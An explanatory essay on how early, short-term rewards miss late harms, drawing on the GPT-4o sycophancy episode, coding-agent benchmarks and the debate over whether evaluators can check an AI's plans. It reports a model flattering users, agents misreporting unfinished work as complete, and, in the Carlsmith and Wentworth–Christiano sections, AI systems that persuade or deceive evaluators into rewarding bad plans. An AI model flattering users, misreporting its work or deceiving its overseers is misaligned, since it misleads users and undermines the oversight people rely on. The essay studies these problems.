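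OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes, including to memory and how fresh the model's data were, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

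The checks before launch had similar weaknesses. The results of OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but no evaluation required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

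It is unclear how much delay contributed to this failure. Flattery is visible in the answer, some testers had sensed a problem before launch, and OpenAI recognised it within days, so a better immediate judgment would probably have been enough to stop the update. Some of the harms OpenAI feared, such as emotional over-reliance or the result of an impulsive decision, do develop later, but its account includes no measurements of them. The account also includes no separate test of the new reward, so any estimate of how much the ratings contributed rests on OpenAI's early assessment. Controlled experiments on simulated outcomes, described in a later section, give more direct evidence that ratings can rise while usefulness falls.

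Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and consider blocking a launch over behaviour and personality problems, even when user tests look good. It also planned to add an optional early testing phase and give hands-on testing more weight. These changes mainly improve judgments made before launch. OpenAI addressed delayed consequences most directly in its earlier statement, when it said it was revising its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It did not say how long it would wait before measuring satisfaction.

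### Whether companies have reason enough to measure late harm

The market arguably corrects for much of this already. A feed that makes people miserable eventually loses users, advertisers may leave with them, and courts can impose costs on a company whose users stay. Companies therefore have reason to look for late harm, and some do. Facebook and YouTube ran the comparisons that revealed the reversals, and OpenAI withdrew a model that its test users had liked. Most large platforms also accept some loss of immediate engagement for better quality.

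The reply works best for harms that make people leave within a year or two. Lost users are a late and incomplete signal of harm, as the table above shows. As p rises from 0 to 0.83, sessions double in length while the user's benefit falls from 5 to 0. A company that earns money from time spent would profit throughout this decline and would get its first warning only when the benefit reached 0. If Dana becomes more hostile to her neighbours, part of the harm falls on them, and they may not use the app.

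Companies that want to measure long-term effects also find it difficult. According to Cunningham and colleagues, finding the weights that best retain users over the long run would take many large, lengthy experiments, and the industry has no agreed method. Platforms can survey people about particular posts and train a model to predict the answers, as five of the seven at the workshop did. But one platform reported that such predictions typically correlate at only about 0.2 with people's actual answers, and most ranking changes move overall satisfaction too little to detect.

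Large legal settlements strengthen the incentive to avoid late harm, though they may come long after the people who chose the ranking weights have left for other jobs. Settlements may also make companies warier of studying late harm, because plaintiffs can use the research against them. In a 2023 case, Massachusetts quoted Meta's internal research, including a finding that only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on themselves, compared with 35% when it was on by default.

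## Coding agents rewarded for passing tests today

Late effects are easier to study in software than in social media, because the next change to a program can come within hours and researchers can have an AI system make it. *Coding agents* are language models that read files, edit code and run commands, and they are often trained with a simple, early reward. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) reports that an attempt commonly receives a yes-or-no reward based on whether the submitted code passes the tests. *SWE-MILE* (2026) likewise describes the test result of the final patch (a set of edits to existing code) as the typical reward for long programming tasks. The tests run at the end of the attempt, so difficulty maintaining the code later does not affect the reward.

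### Why a brittle fix and a clean one earn the same reward

*Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. An agent has to extend an addition function to handle whole numbers, then two kinds of decimal number, and finally very large whole numbers. It can copy the definition for each type or write one general definition that works for any type. Both versions pass every test. Of the 23 combinations of model and set-up in the study, 17 produced the copies. The difference matters only when someone wants a fifth type, which requires another copy unless the definition is general.

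*Maintainability* is the international software quality standard's term for how effectively people can modify software without introducing defects or making it worse, as summarised in *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026). *Technical debt* is the extra work that a shortcut causes later. A *regression* occurs when a change makes a previously passing test fail. *SWE-CI* cites an estimate that maintenance accounts for 60% to 80% of software's lifetime cost, so a reward that ignores maintenance leaves out much of the total value.

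Unlike the failing streets in the road plan, the copied definitions are visible to a reviewer on the day of the rating. The reviewer still has to predict whether anyone will want a fifth type. If nobody does, the copies do no harm. Zhu and colleagues decided in advance what counted as good structure and wrote hidden checks for it, based on established programming principles. Of 483 attempts at 21 small tasks, 64 (13%) passed all the functional tests but failed the structural check. This shows how often code that experts would call badly structured passes the tests, but someone has to make the later changes to find out how much harder bad structure makes them.

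### Following an agent's code through later changes

SWE-CI, released in March 2026, does this with 100 tasks from 68 Python projects. Each task starts from an old version of a project and targets a later version, which is on average 233 days and 71 commits (saved sets of changes) ahead. One agent, the "architect", examines the failing tests and writes up to five requirements. A second, the "programmer", edits the code to meet them but is not allowed to run the tests. A separate system then runs the tests, and the cycle repeats for up to 20 rounds. Each round starts from the code the previous round left, so early mistakes persist until an agent repairs them.

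To score a version c of the code, Chen and colleagues count the tests it passes, n(c), and compare the count with those of the starting version c₀ and the target c\*:

a(c) = (n(c) − n(c₀)) / (n(c\*) − n(c₀)) if c passes at least as many tests as c₀

a(c) = (n(c) − n(c₀)) / n(c₀) if it passes fewer

A score of 1 means that the code has caught up with the target, and −1 means that the agents have broken every test that originally passed. The *EvoScore* is a weighted average over N rounds:

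EvoScore = (γ·a(c₁) + γ²·a(c₂) + … + γ^N·a(c_N)) / (γ + γ² + … + γ^N)

Here γ is at least 1, so later rounds count at least as much as earlier ones. Discounting in reinforcement learning instead gives later rewards less weight.

Suppose the starting code passes 100 tests and the target passes 120. Two agents work for three rounds, with these results (a(c) in brackets):

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | EvoScore, γ = 1 | EvoScore, γ = 2 |
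|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 116 (0.8) | 112 (0.6) | 108 (0.4) | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Agent B | 104 (0.2) | 112 (0.6) | 120 (1.0) | 0.60 | 0.77 |

A reward given after round 1 would strongly favour A, whose later changes cause regressions. A and B have the same plain average, but B scores much higher with γ = 2.

Chen and colleagues tested 20 models from eight companies. Most avoided regressions for an entire task less than a quarter of the time, and only two, both Claude Opus models, did so more than half the time. Within each company, newer models always scored higher, and the gains were larger among models released in 2026. This improvement suggests that passing tests today and maintainability mostly go together, since several years of training on tests should have made maintenance worse if the two usually conflicted. However, companies changed much else about their training over the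 same period.

As γ increased, models from MiniMax, OpenAI and DeepSeek fell in the rankings, while Kimi, GLM and Qwen models rose. Chen and colleagues suspect that different training strategies caused this but did not test it. Agents may also fall behind in later rounds simply because they tend to meet the easy requirements first and leave the hard ones.

The agents in SWE-CI maintained programs that people had designed, whereas those in *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) have to extend programs they designed themselves. The agent builds a program from scratch and then extends it through a series of checkpoints, seeing a description of what the program should do but never the tests. One task is a code-search tool that first handles Python, then JavaScript and C++, and later Go, Rust and Java. An agent that writes Python-specific logic throughout the first version has a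 lot to rewrite when the other languages are added.

The latest version of the benchmark has 36 problems and 196 checkpoints. *StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier version with 20 problems, so success rates from the two versions are not directly comparable. In the latest version, the best of 15 models, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints, and no model completed a whole problem. Counting only the tests for each checkpoint's new features raises GPT 5.5's rate to 28.1%. So at about 13% of checkpoints, the new features worked but something from an earlier stage did not.

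Orlanski and colleagues also measured the code itself. *Structural erosion*, the share of a program's complexity that is in its most complex functions, rose in 77% of runs. *Verbosity*, the share of redundant or duplicated lines, rose in 75.5%. In one run, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. Compared with 473 Python projects on GitHub, the agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose and twice as eroded. Erosion also rose in human projects, but in fewer of them (53%). They also report that agents' code deteriorates several times faster, but this comparison is less reliable because each checkpoint adds a whole feature, whereas the amount of work between two sampled commits can vary widely.

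Prompts that warned against bloat or required a plan lowered erosion and verbosity in the first version of the code but had little effect on how fast it deteriorated afterwards. They also hurt test performance. With the warning against bloat, GPT 5.5 passed every test at only 9.2% of checkpoints.

### Whether untidy code causes the later failures

There is only weak evidence that the messy code agents write makes later work fail.

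The most careful comparison is by Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* They took 1,377 programming tasks from four benchmarks, deleted the contents of the relevant functions and had an agent rewrite them. The agent's version had to pass the same tests as the human original. An agent then attempted the same follow-up task on each version, so the only planned difference was whether a human or an agent had written the starting code.

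*Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?* tested four models on four benchmarks, giving 16 comparisons. Agents did worse on agent-written code than on human-written code in 12 of them, by 1 to 13 percentage points. They did equally well in one and better in three, though the largest of these three differences comes from only 16 tasks. An abstract of the work describes the disadvantage as consistent, which is a little strong. The average drop was about 4 points for bug fixes and 8 for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does).

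Standard measures of the first version's complexity and length did not predict which follow-up tasks would fail. The clearest warning sign was agent code that handled invalid input or errors differently from the human code, such as by returning a default value where the human code raised an error. When Patel and colleagues had a model examine failures that followed such differences, it traced only about a fifth of the failures to them. The follow-up tests also came from projects built on the human version, so agent code could fail them just because it behaved differently, even if it was no harder to maintain.

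Two other studies suggest that untidy code is not the main problem. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) ran each later task twice, starting once from the developers' code history and once from the agent's. Agents did worse when building on their own earlier work, but because of test failures they had left unrepaired, not because the code was harder to maintain. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (2026), agents received short reports on the complexity and test coverage of their code while they worked. Erosion fell for all four models on two benchmarks, but the reports had no detectable effect on whether the code passed hidden tests.

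A bug that is already in the code when the episode ends is an early effect that the reward didn't reflect because the tests were incomplete or nobody ran the old ones. Developers can fix that with better tests, without waiting. Only the harm from poor structure is hard to observe on the day, and so far it looks like the smaller part of the total. But the follow-up tasks in these studies are few and short, and structural problems may take longer to build up.

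A small bug can still become a serious one later, because the next agent may not look for it. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected work that one agent had submitted as complete but that failed hidden tests. A second agent then received this work with the original request and no hint that anything was wrong. On the benchmark DeepSWE, the inherited work typically already passed 98% of the tests. Yet the five models tested succeeded 21 to 54 percentage points less often than when they did the same tasks from scratch. In most of the failed runs, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start. Li and colleagues call this *acceptance bias*, meaning that the agent treats the existing work as settled and does not check it against the request.

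### What changes when tasks come in sequence

Most coding benchmarks give the agent a clean copy of human-written code for every task. *Beyond Isolated Tasks* (Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this overstates agents' performance. Its dataset, SWE-STEPS (later SWE-STEP), contains 168 chains of related changes from six Python projects, 963 changes in all. Agents either made each change on clean code or worked through the chain, building on their own earlier code.

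Testing the changes in isolation overstated success by up to about 20 percentage points. On a subset of 80 changes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 66% in isolation and 44% in sequence, while GPT 5.2 Chat completed 56% and 49%. *EvoClaw* reports a larger drop for 12 models, from over 80% on isolated tasks to at most 38% in continuous development.

Bad code explains only part of such gaps. Shastry and colleagues had another model classify Claude Sonnet 4.5's 45 failures in sequence, and in 20 of them the agent had gone back to solving an earlier request. In one case, leftover test logs from the first change led it to redo that change instead of making the third. An agent could lose track of the conversation in this way even when the code is clean.

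Models from late 2026 still have trouble with long sequences of requests. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) presents 69 tasks, each with 5 to 15 requests, or steps, and a time limit of two to four hours per step. The best-performing model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of steps but completed every step of a task in only 18.5% of runs.

The gap between those two figures does not show that its work deteriorated, because even if every step had an independent 56.8% chance of success, a typical eight-step task would succeed only about 1% of the time. There is better evidence that early failures cause later ones: across all nine models, steps succeeded 70% of the time after a success and 14% after a failure. But this difference may also arise because some tasks are hard throughout. Zeng and colleagues propose to separate the two explanations by starting each step from a correct solution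 to the earlier ones, but have not yet done so.

The agents in this study rarely ran out of time. In 52% of failed steps, they reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problem. Often they had checked it only with tests they wrote, which were based on their misreading of the request.

Feedback from outside tests helps a great deal. Sobal and colleagues had seven openly available models build a web server and then change it up to 100 times. Without feedback, every model failed within five or six requests. When they could see which tests had failed and try again, some got up to 12 times as far. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* that the strongest of 12 models completed 72.1% of tasks when it received feedback on new and unmet requirements. But the 12 models together recovered from only 15.4% of failed stages within two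 corrections.

None of these benchmarks can show that the timing of the reward caused the failures, because none compares a model trained with early rewards to the same model trained with later ones. Weak skills, losing track of earlier requests, and habits learned from poorly maintained public code could all produce similar results.

### Code in real use

A simulated sequence of changes also differs from years of use. SWE-CI compresses months of development into at most 20 rounds. It uses only periods in which a project's *dependencies*, the outside software it relies on, stayed the same, which removes a common reason for old code to break. It also doesn't simulate growth in the number of users or the departure of programmers who understand the system.

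Evidence from real projects is more reassuring. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) examined 37,623 proposed changes to public GitHub projects, most by five commercial agents and the rest by people. Kraishan could track 26,283 accepted changes for the next 90 days. Developers undid 11.5% of the human changes, 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those by Devin. The rates for the other three agents were statistically indistinguishable from the human rate. No agent's code needed measurably more follow-up work per changed line than human code did.

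These results are hard to reconcile with a sharp rise in maintenance work within three months, at least in fairly popular public projects. They are weaker evidence about code quality itself. People may give agents the simple, well-specified tasks, and human reviewers had often examined the code before accepting it. The measure can also miss poor structure in files that nobody has needed to change yet. The data end in July 2025, so they cover much weaker agents than those now in use, which people probably trust with larger changes.

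### Attempts to reward maintainable code

Developers can try to make the reward reflect some of the problems that code causes later. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* describes one method, Gagar. When several attempts at a task pass the tests, an AI grader inspects the code, runs further checks and ranks the attempts by qualities such as precision, avoiding side effects and following the project's conventions. Training then gives less weight to the lower-ranked attempts. Compared with a simple pass-or-fail reward, Gagar raised pass rates on DeepSWE in the later stages of training, and agents needed fewer turns. These results are encouraging, but the grader still has to predict which code will be easy to change, and pass rates don't measure whether those predictions are right.

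Some of the guesses in Gagar's grader may be wrong. For example, it favors small changes, but Chen and colleagues found that all 20 models wrote shorter patches than the human developers and also scored worse on a standard index of maintainability. They suggest that the extra lines in the human patches often improved the code's structure. If so, favoring small changes could discourage those improvements.

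Rewarding the index itself would have its own problems. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) reports that when agents had to refactor the same code repeatedly, the first pass sharply improved standard quality scores. Later passes barely improved them further, but added code and made its parts more dependent on one another. Training that heavily rewarded such scores might produce similar changes.

Rewards could also come from users' later experience. *The Verification Horizon* reports that developers of coding agents mostly extract user feedback from old interaction logs and use it in the next round of training. These logs could include complaints about bugs that users found days or weeks after the first answer, though it may be hard to tell which earlier change caused each bug.

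A more direct method would reward a patch according to how well another agent completes a later change to the same code. The experiment by Patel and colleagues already includes the necessary first task, follow-up and tests for both. In the earlier notation, this would move some of the late value L into the reward. Each attempt would take more compute, since it would need at least one more long episode. The reward would also depend on the second agent's skill and on which follow-up the developer chose. An agent could learn to prepare for the usual follow-ups while neglecting changes nobody had thought to include.

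## Whether predicting a plan's effects is as hard as making the plan

A second agent can test a patch by building on it the same afternoon, but nobody can try out ten years of road maintenance that way. Whoever rates the road plan has to predict what it will do. This suggests an argument that judging a plan is as hard as making one:

1. A plan is good or bad because of its effects.
2. To judge a plan before anyone carries it out, an evaluator has to predict those effects.
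3. Predicting effects is the hard part of planning.
4. So the evaluator faces the same hard task as the planner and has no advantage.

The premise about effects is nearly true of road maintenance, because even a fair and legal plan is bad if it ruins the roads.

To choose between two plans, officials only need to know which is better, so they can ignore anything that would happen under both, such as the decay of a bridge that neither plan affects. The premise that the evaluator must predict the effects is therefore slightly too strong.

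The claim that prediction is the hard part of planning is the weakest, because a planner also has to search. If the city has 40 streets and a plan assigns each to one of ten years, there are 10⁴⁰ possible plans. Even a planner with perfect foresight would have to find a good one among them, whereas the officials have to predict the effects of only one. If each prediction takes an amount of work c, a planner who considers n plans does nc work, while an evaluator of one plan does c.

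Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* gives the example of someone who has no idea how to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year, but can recognise good next steps when an AI system suggests them. By rewarding good suggestions, the person could reach a distant goal with a system that pursues only immediate reward. Carlsmith grants that some important tasks may be too hard for people to check. He adds that if the system can persuade the person to reward plans that don't work, it will produce plans that look good and fail. Whether such approval is safe to use as a reward is a separate dispute.

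The example depends on the person being able to recognise good steps, but according to the argument above, they can't. The comparison of difficulty also leaves out that a planner can keep to plans it understands, while an evaluator has to assess whatever plan it is given.

### Wentworth and Christiano on checking other people's work

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, denies that checking a solution is generally easier than producing one. One of his counterexamples is the task of writing a computer program that eventually stops. Such a program is easy to write, since it could just print a single word, but no procedure can tell for every possible program whether it stops. He thinks the usual intuition comes from NP, a class of problems defined as those whose solutions are easy to check.

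In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth applies this view to ordinary purchases. He believes that most things in his house, including his keyboard and fridge, have faults he would have paid to avoid. He didn't know what to look for when he bought them, so the manufacturers had little reason to fix the faults. A commenter replied that a buyer with limited time only needs goods that make life better, even if more research would reveal possible improvements.

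In another of Wentworth's examples, a product works only if all 100 workers do their parts correctly. When it fails at launch, the worker who built one backup part cannot tell, even in hindsight, whether that part was to blame. Similarly, the officials would see the outer streets failing in year seven, but they might not be able to tell whether the plan, the contractor or the weather was responsible.

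In an online debate with Wentworth about the stopping-program example, Christiano replied that an evaluator can refuse work that is too hard to check. For example, an evaluator who asked for a program that stops can send back one they cannot understand. If they asked for a pile of sand over six inches tall and got one that is barely taller, they can ask for a bigger pile. Like Leike, Christiano argued that other AI systems can point out flaws, such as security holes, which people can then confirm.

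Wentworth answered that checking is much harder against an adversary. Someone who wants to deceive an evaluator will look for work that passes inspection, so the evaluator has to be right about every case. He suggested that reviewing papers seems easy only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. If missing one meant a death sentence, almost nobody would feel qualified to review. Christiano replied that nobody would be qualified to write papers on those terms either, and that a meaningful chance of catching fraud is enough for delegation.

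Christiano had also looked at entries in a contest for programs with hidden malicious behaviour, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. He asked for examples where this was hard. Wentworth considered the lack of examples weak evidence, because people would mostly fail to notice a successful deception. Serious errors can also go unnoticed when no one is trying to deceive. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years before finding the error, although the proof contained everything they needed to check it.

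Christiano seems to have the better argument about software because, as he points out, a critic can settle a dispute about a security hole by carrying out the attack. If a second AI system warns that the road plan will cause the outer streets to fail in year seven, the officials can't settle the matter with a similar test. They just have another forecast, which the first system may dispute. The critic can still help by pointing to a soil survey that the plan ignored, or to a nearby city that regretted postponing its drainage work.

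Refusing work that is hard to check is also less useful here. Nobody can fully check what any plan will do in year seven, so the city would have to reject every plan, and its roads would keep ageing. The officials could insist on familiar methods, whose effects they can predict better, but they would give up any unfamiliar plan that is an improvement.

### Plans that people could not have made

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk, makes a stronger claim about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He writes that people cannot "inspect an AGI's output to determine whether the consequences will be good", because the output first passes through a huge and partly unknown world. He is mainly concerned with *pivotal acts*, actions drastic enough to stop anyone else from building an AI system that destroys the world. If people cannot already carry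 out such an act, a plan for it must use some fact available to the AI system but not to them, so they cannot work out all the plan's results from their own knowledge.

Yudkowsky compares this to showing someone in the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. They could study the whole design and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physical laws they have never heard of. But if they had electricity, they could switch it on and judge its most obvious result by feeling the cold air, even though they couldn't have judged the design in advance.

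Christiano (2022) replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that the claim is "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He thinks it doesn't fit experience in research and development, where checking work is much easier than producing it in virtually every field. When asked for examples, he named papers in computer science, software, theories in physics, and computer chips.

Most of these examples involve something that already exists. Christiano wanted the evaluator to be able to use the software, and noted that judging a machine learning paper often takes independent replications or a look at the code. He found it completely clear that a chip is easier to evaluate than to make if the evaluator can run experiments on the finished product. He also thought a chip's design and manufacturing process were almost certainly easier to evaluate than to produce, though he had less first-hand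 experience of that. Evaluating the design and process is the closest case to the road plan. His reply is good evidence that people can supervise research with frequent tests, but weaker evidence about a plan whose main effects nobody can test for years.

Christiano also questions whether AI systems will know so many things that people don't. He thinks it quite possible that most of their scientific knowledge will come from explicit reasoning and inquiry that human scientists would recognise. In that case, a system could present the experiments behind its plan, and people could repeat them. Yudkowsky's standard is also very demanding. Officials don't need to foresee every effect of a road plan, only enough to tell whether it is likely to be better than the alternatives. His standard makes more sense if the planner may be hostile and a single hidden effect could be fatal.

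### Results from complexity theory

For simplified planning problems, theorists can prove how hard it is to check a plan and how hard it is to find one. In the simplest version, the rules are known and nothing happens by chance. A situation is a list of conditions that are true or false, such as "the drain under Mill Street is sound". Each action requires certain conditions and changes others. To check a plan, an evaluator starts from the initial situation, applies the actions one by one, and sees whether the goal holds at the end. A plan of 40 actions takes 40 steps to check. If the planner can choose among 20 actions at each step, there are about 10⁵² possible plans of that length.

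Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is *PSPACE-complete*. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with an amount of memory that grows only moderately (polynomially) with the size of the problem. Nobody knows a fast general method for such problems. The result holds even if each action has at most two preconditions and two effects. The exact difficulty is still unknown when each action has one precondition and one effect, the case that Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) study in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*.

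Part of this difficulty comes from the length of the plans. Thirty true-or-false conditions allow about a billion situations, and even the shortest solution may pass through a large share of them, so checking it step by step could also take very long. If only reasonably short plans count, checking one is fast, but deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, and theorists believe that this is still hard.

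Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (1998), in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, added chance. They illustrate the problem with a beach where a planner has two actions. Digging produces a moat half the time. An attempt to build a sand castle succeeds half the time if there is a moat and a quarter of the time if there isn't, and a failed attempt destroys an existing moat half the time. Consider the plan "dig, dig, build". The probability of a moat after two digs is 3/4, so the plan succeeds with probability

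3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.4375

An evaluator needs only this calculation. To find the best plan with three actions, a planner could repeat it for all eight sequences. The best plan is to try to build three times without digging, which succeeds with probability 1 − (3/4)³ ≈ 0.58. For plans with 20 actions, there are about a million sequences.

The beach has only four possible situations. But a planner can describe a world compactly, by 30 conditions and the rules for changing them, in which chance can spread the results of one plan across a billion situations. Littman and colleagues proved that evaluating a plan in such a world is *PP-complete*. PP (probabilistic polynomial time) includes questions such as whether more than half of the possible settings of a row of switches make a formula true. Even a plan with a single action can be this hard to evaluate, because that action can set 30 switches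 at random and succeed only if their settings make the formula true.

Finding a short plan in such a world is *NP^PP-complete*. Roughly, a computer could solve the problem by guessing a plan and then answering a PP question about it. Suppose the planner sets 20 switches and chance sets another 30. An evaluator checking one plan by brute force would go through about a billion combinations, and a planner trying every plan would go through about a million times as many. Few theorists expect any of these problems to have fast solutions, but nobody has proved that all of them lack one.

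Chance makes evaluating a plan hard, but usually no harder than finding a good one, because a planner has to evaluate a plan to tell whether it is good. Littman and colleagues found that for plans with loops in compactly described worlds, evaluating and finding are both PSPACE-complete, so the evaluator has no advantage in those cases.

Evaluating a plan appears to be harder than finding one when plans can leave the order of their steps open, because the evaluator may have to average over every permitted order. In a world small enough to list every situation, this evaluation is PP-complete, while finding a good plan is only NP-complete. The planner can avoid the averaging by choosing a plan with a fixed order. Wentworth's stopping program has the same structure, and Christiano's remedy works here too, since the evaluator can send the plan back and ask for a fixed order.

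These theorems concern the hardest instances, and ordinary ones may be much easier. They assume that the evaluator knows the rules and sees the whole plan. If the officials approve only the first year's work and leave the rest to the AI system, they also have to predict what it will choose later, which could involve much of the difficulty of search.

### Estimating a plan's value by simulation

The evaluation result concerns an exact question, such as whether a plan's chance of success is above 50%, where even 50.0001% counts as above. Officials would usually accept a close estimate, which takes much less computation if they have a reliable simulator. They can run the plan many times in the simulator, with different random weather and traffic each time, and average the results.

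Suppose they want to know the probability that the roads will meet a certain standard in year ten. About 740 runs will put their estimate within five percentage points of the simulator's true probability at least 95% of the time. The number of runs is the same for a city with 10 streets and one with 10,000, though each run takes longer for the larger city. If the ten-year cost varies between runs with a standard deviation of $20 million, the average cost over 400 runs has a standard error of $20 million/√400 = $1 million.

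Ng and Jordan (2013), in *PEGASUS*, use this idea to compare many policies (rules for choosing actions). They fix the random numbers in advance and test every policy on the same scenarios, so that no policy looks better merely because it faced easier conditions, such as milder winters. They prove that the number of scenarios needed depends on the desired precision, how far ahead the evaluation reaches and how varied the policies are, but not on how many situations are possible.

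Finding a near-optimal plan with a simulator can take far more computation than evaluating one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a planning method whose computation likewise doesn't depend on the number of situations but grows exponentially with the horizon. It needs on the order of (A/ε)^H simulator calls, where A is the number of actions, ε the permitted error and H the effective horizon. With ten actions, an error of 0.1 and a horizon of ten steps, that is about 10²⁰ calls. Evaluating one ten-step plan with 740 runs takes 7,400 calls. Other planning methods need less computation when the world has few situations or the planner considers only simple policies, but the evaluator still needs to test only one plan.

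But small samples can miss rare disasters. If a disaster has probability r in each run, the chance that N independent runs all miss it is (1 − r)^N. Suppose the road plan is worth 12 units in ordinary runs, but in one run in 1,000 a storm overwhelms the neglected drains and causes a loss of 20,000. The true average is 12 − 20 = −8. The officials have about a 48% chance of seeing no disaster in 740 runs, and would then estimate the value at 12.

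The required sample grows quickly as disasters become rarer. By a rule of thumb in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), estimating a probability of 10^−r to within 10% takes about 10^(r+2) samples, which is 100,000 for the storm. *Bayesian Sequential Quantum Amplitude Estimation for Rare-Event Structural Failure Probability* (2026) gives an engineering example with a failure probability of about 1.5 in 100,000. Of 30 simulations with 16,000 samples each, 70% contained no failures. According to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), a one-in-a-billion chance of failure could still produce many failures when more than a billion users are running AI agents.

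Evaluators can reduce the number of runs by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur and giving those runs less weight. If the officials simulate the storm in one run in ten instead of one in 1,000, they count each storm run at a hundredth of its normal weight. About 74 of 740 runs would then include the storm, and the weighted result would still be correct on average. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses this method, called *importance sampling*, to estimate how often language models make rare errors, and uses earlier failures to choose where to concentrate the samples. The officials would need to know, or discover from earlier runs, that storms are the danger. Their simulator would also have to include the connection between neglected drains and flooding.

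### The model of the world

If a simulator is wrong about the roads, drawing more samples from it won't correct the error. A planner can make the error worse by searching for plans that score well because of it. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) studies simulators that language models write as computer code. Such a simulator can get a rare rule wrong and still pass every check on randomly sampled play, because the checks never trigger that rule. If each check has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering the rule, 1,000 checks will all miss it about 37% of the time. A planner using the simulator then seeks out the situations the checks missed.

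Random errors in a forecast cause a similar problem. Suppose 1,000 candidate plans are equally good, and the planner's forecast of each plan's value has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10. The plan with the best forecast will look about 32 units better than it is. If the officials use the same forecast, they will agree with the planner, and their check will add nothing. If they use a forecast with independent errors, they will probably rate the plan as about average. A somewhat less accurate forecast can therefore be useful to an evaluator, as long as its errors are independent of the planner's.

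The advantage in search leaves the evaluator with one serious difficulty, getting an accurate model of the world. The planner also needs a model, but it may differ from the evaluator's. The officials may know from experience that the outer districts stand on clay, while the AI system may have found a pattern in thousands of other cities' records that no official has seen. If the officials' model leaves out something important, they may reject a good plan or accept a bad one, even if they have few plans to examine. They can ask the system for its assumptions about soil, traffic and rainfall, and check these against existing records. This is easier than forecasting the condition of the roads from scratch, but officials cannot determine from past records how much rain will fall in year seven, and forecasts tend to be less accurate further into the future.

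## How forecasting accuracy falls as the horizon lengthens

People forecast year seven less accurately than next year, but better than by guessing. The officials' rating of a ten-year road plan therefore contains some information about late effects, but it is less reliable than a rating of a one-year plan. Most of the evidence on forecasting accuracy covers horizons of under a year, and it comes from yes-or-no questions about events rather than from comparisons of plans.

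### How to score a forecast

The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the *Brier score*, (f − x)², where f is the probability the forecaster gave and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose three engineers forecast which of ten streets will need rebuilding within five years, and two streets eventually do.

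| Engineer | Forecasts | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% for every street | 0.16 |
| Ben | 50% for four streets, including the two that fail, and 0% for the rest | 0.10 |
| Cara | 90% for the same four streets and 0% for the rest | 0.164 |

*Calibration* is how closely forecast probabilities match observed frequencies. Ana and Ben are perfectly calibrated, but Cara is overconfident, because only half of the streets she rated at 90% failed. *Discrimination*, also called resolution, is the ability to separate events that will happen from events that won't. Ana has none, while Ben and Cara have the same amount. For deciding which streets to repair first, Ana's forecasts would be useless and Cara's would be as useful as Ben's. But a city that believed Cara's numbers would budget to rebuild 3.6 streets instead of two.

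The Brier score combines both qualities with a third quantity, the uncertainty that comes from how common the event is:

Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − discrimination

With a failure rate of 20%, the uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Cara's score is 0.064 + 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.164. The uncertainty term makes scores on different sets of questions hard to compare. If only one street in 100 failed, someone who knew nothing about roads could score 0.01 by saying 0% every time.

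### Long questions and early forecasts

A forecast can be "long-range" because there is a long time between the question opening and the answer being known, or because someone makes the forecast long before the answer is known. Suppose a website posts a question in January 2020 about whether a bridge will close by January 2030. A forecast made in December 2029 belongs to a ten-year question but looks only one month ahead. It is also easier to get right, because the forecaster already knows whether the bridge closed in the first 119 months.

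*Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, by the pseudonymous researcher niplav, compares accuracy both within and across questions, using about 44,000 forecasts from PredictionBook and 48,000 from Metaculus, two websites used mostly by hobbyists. Within a single question, forecasts generally improved as the answer approached. Across questions on PredictionBook, those that took longer to resolve received slightly more accurate forecasts, with a correlation of −0.05 between time to resolution and Brier score. On Metaculus, that correlation was indistinguishable from zero.

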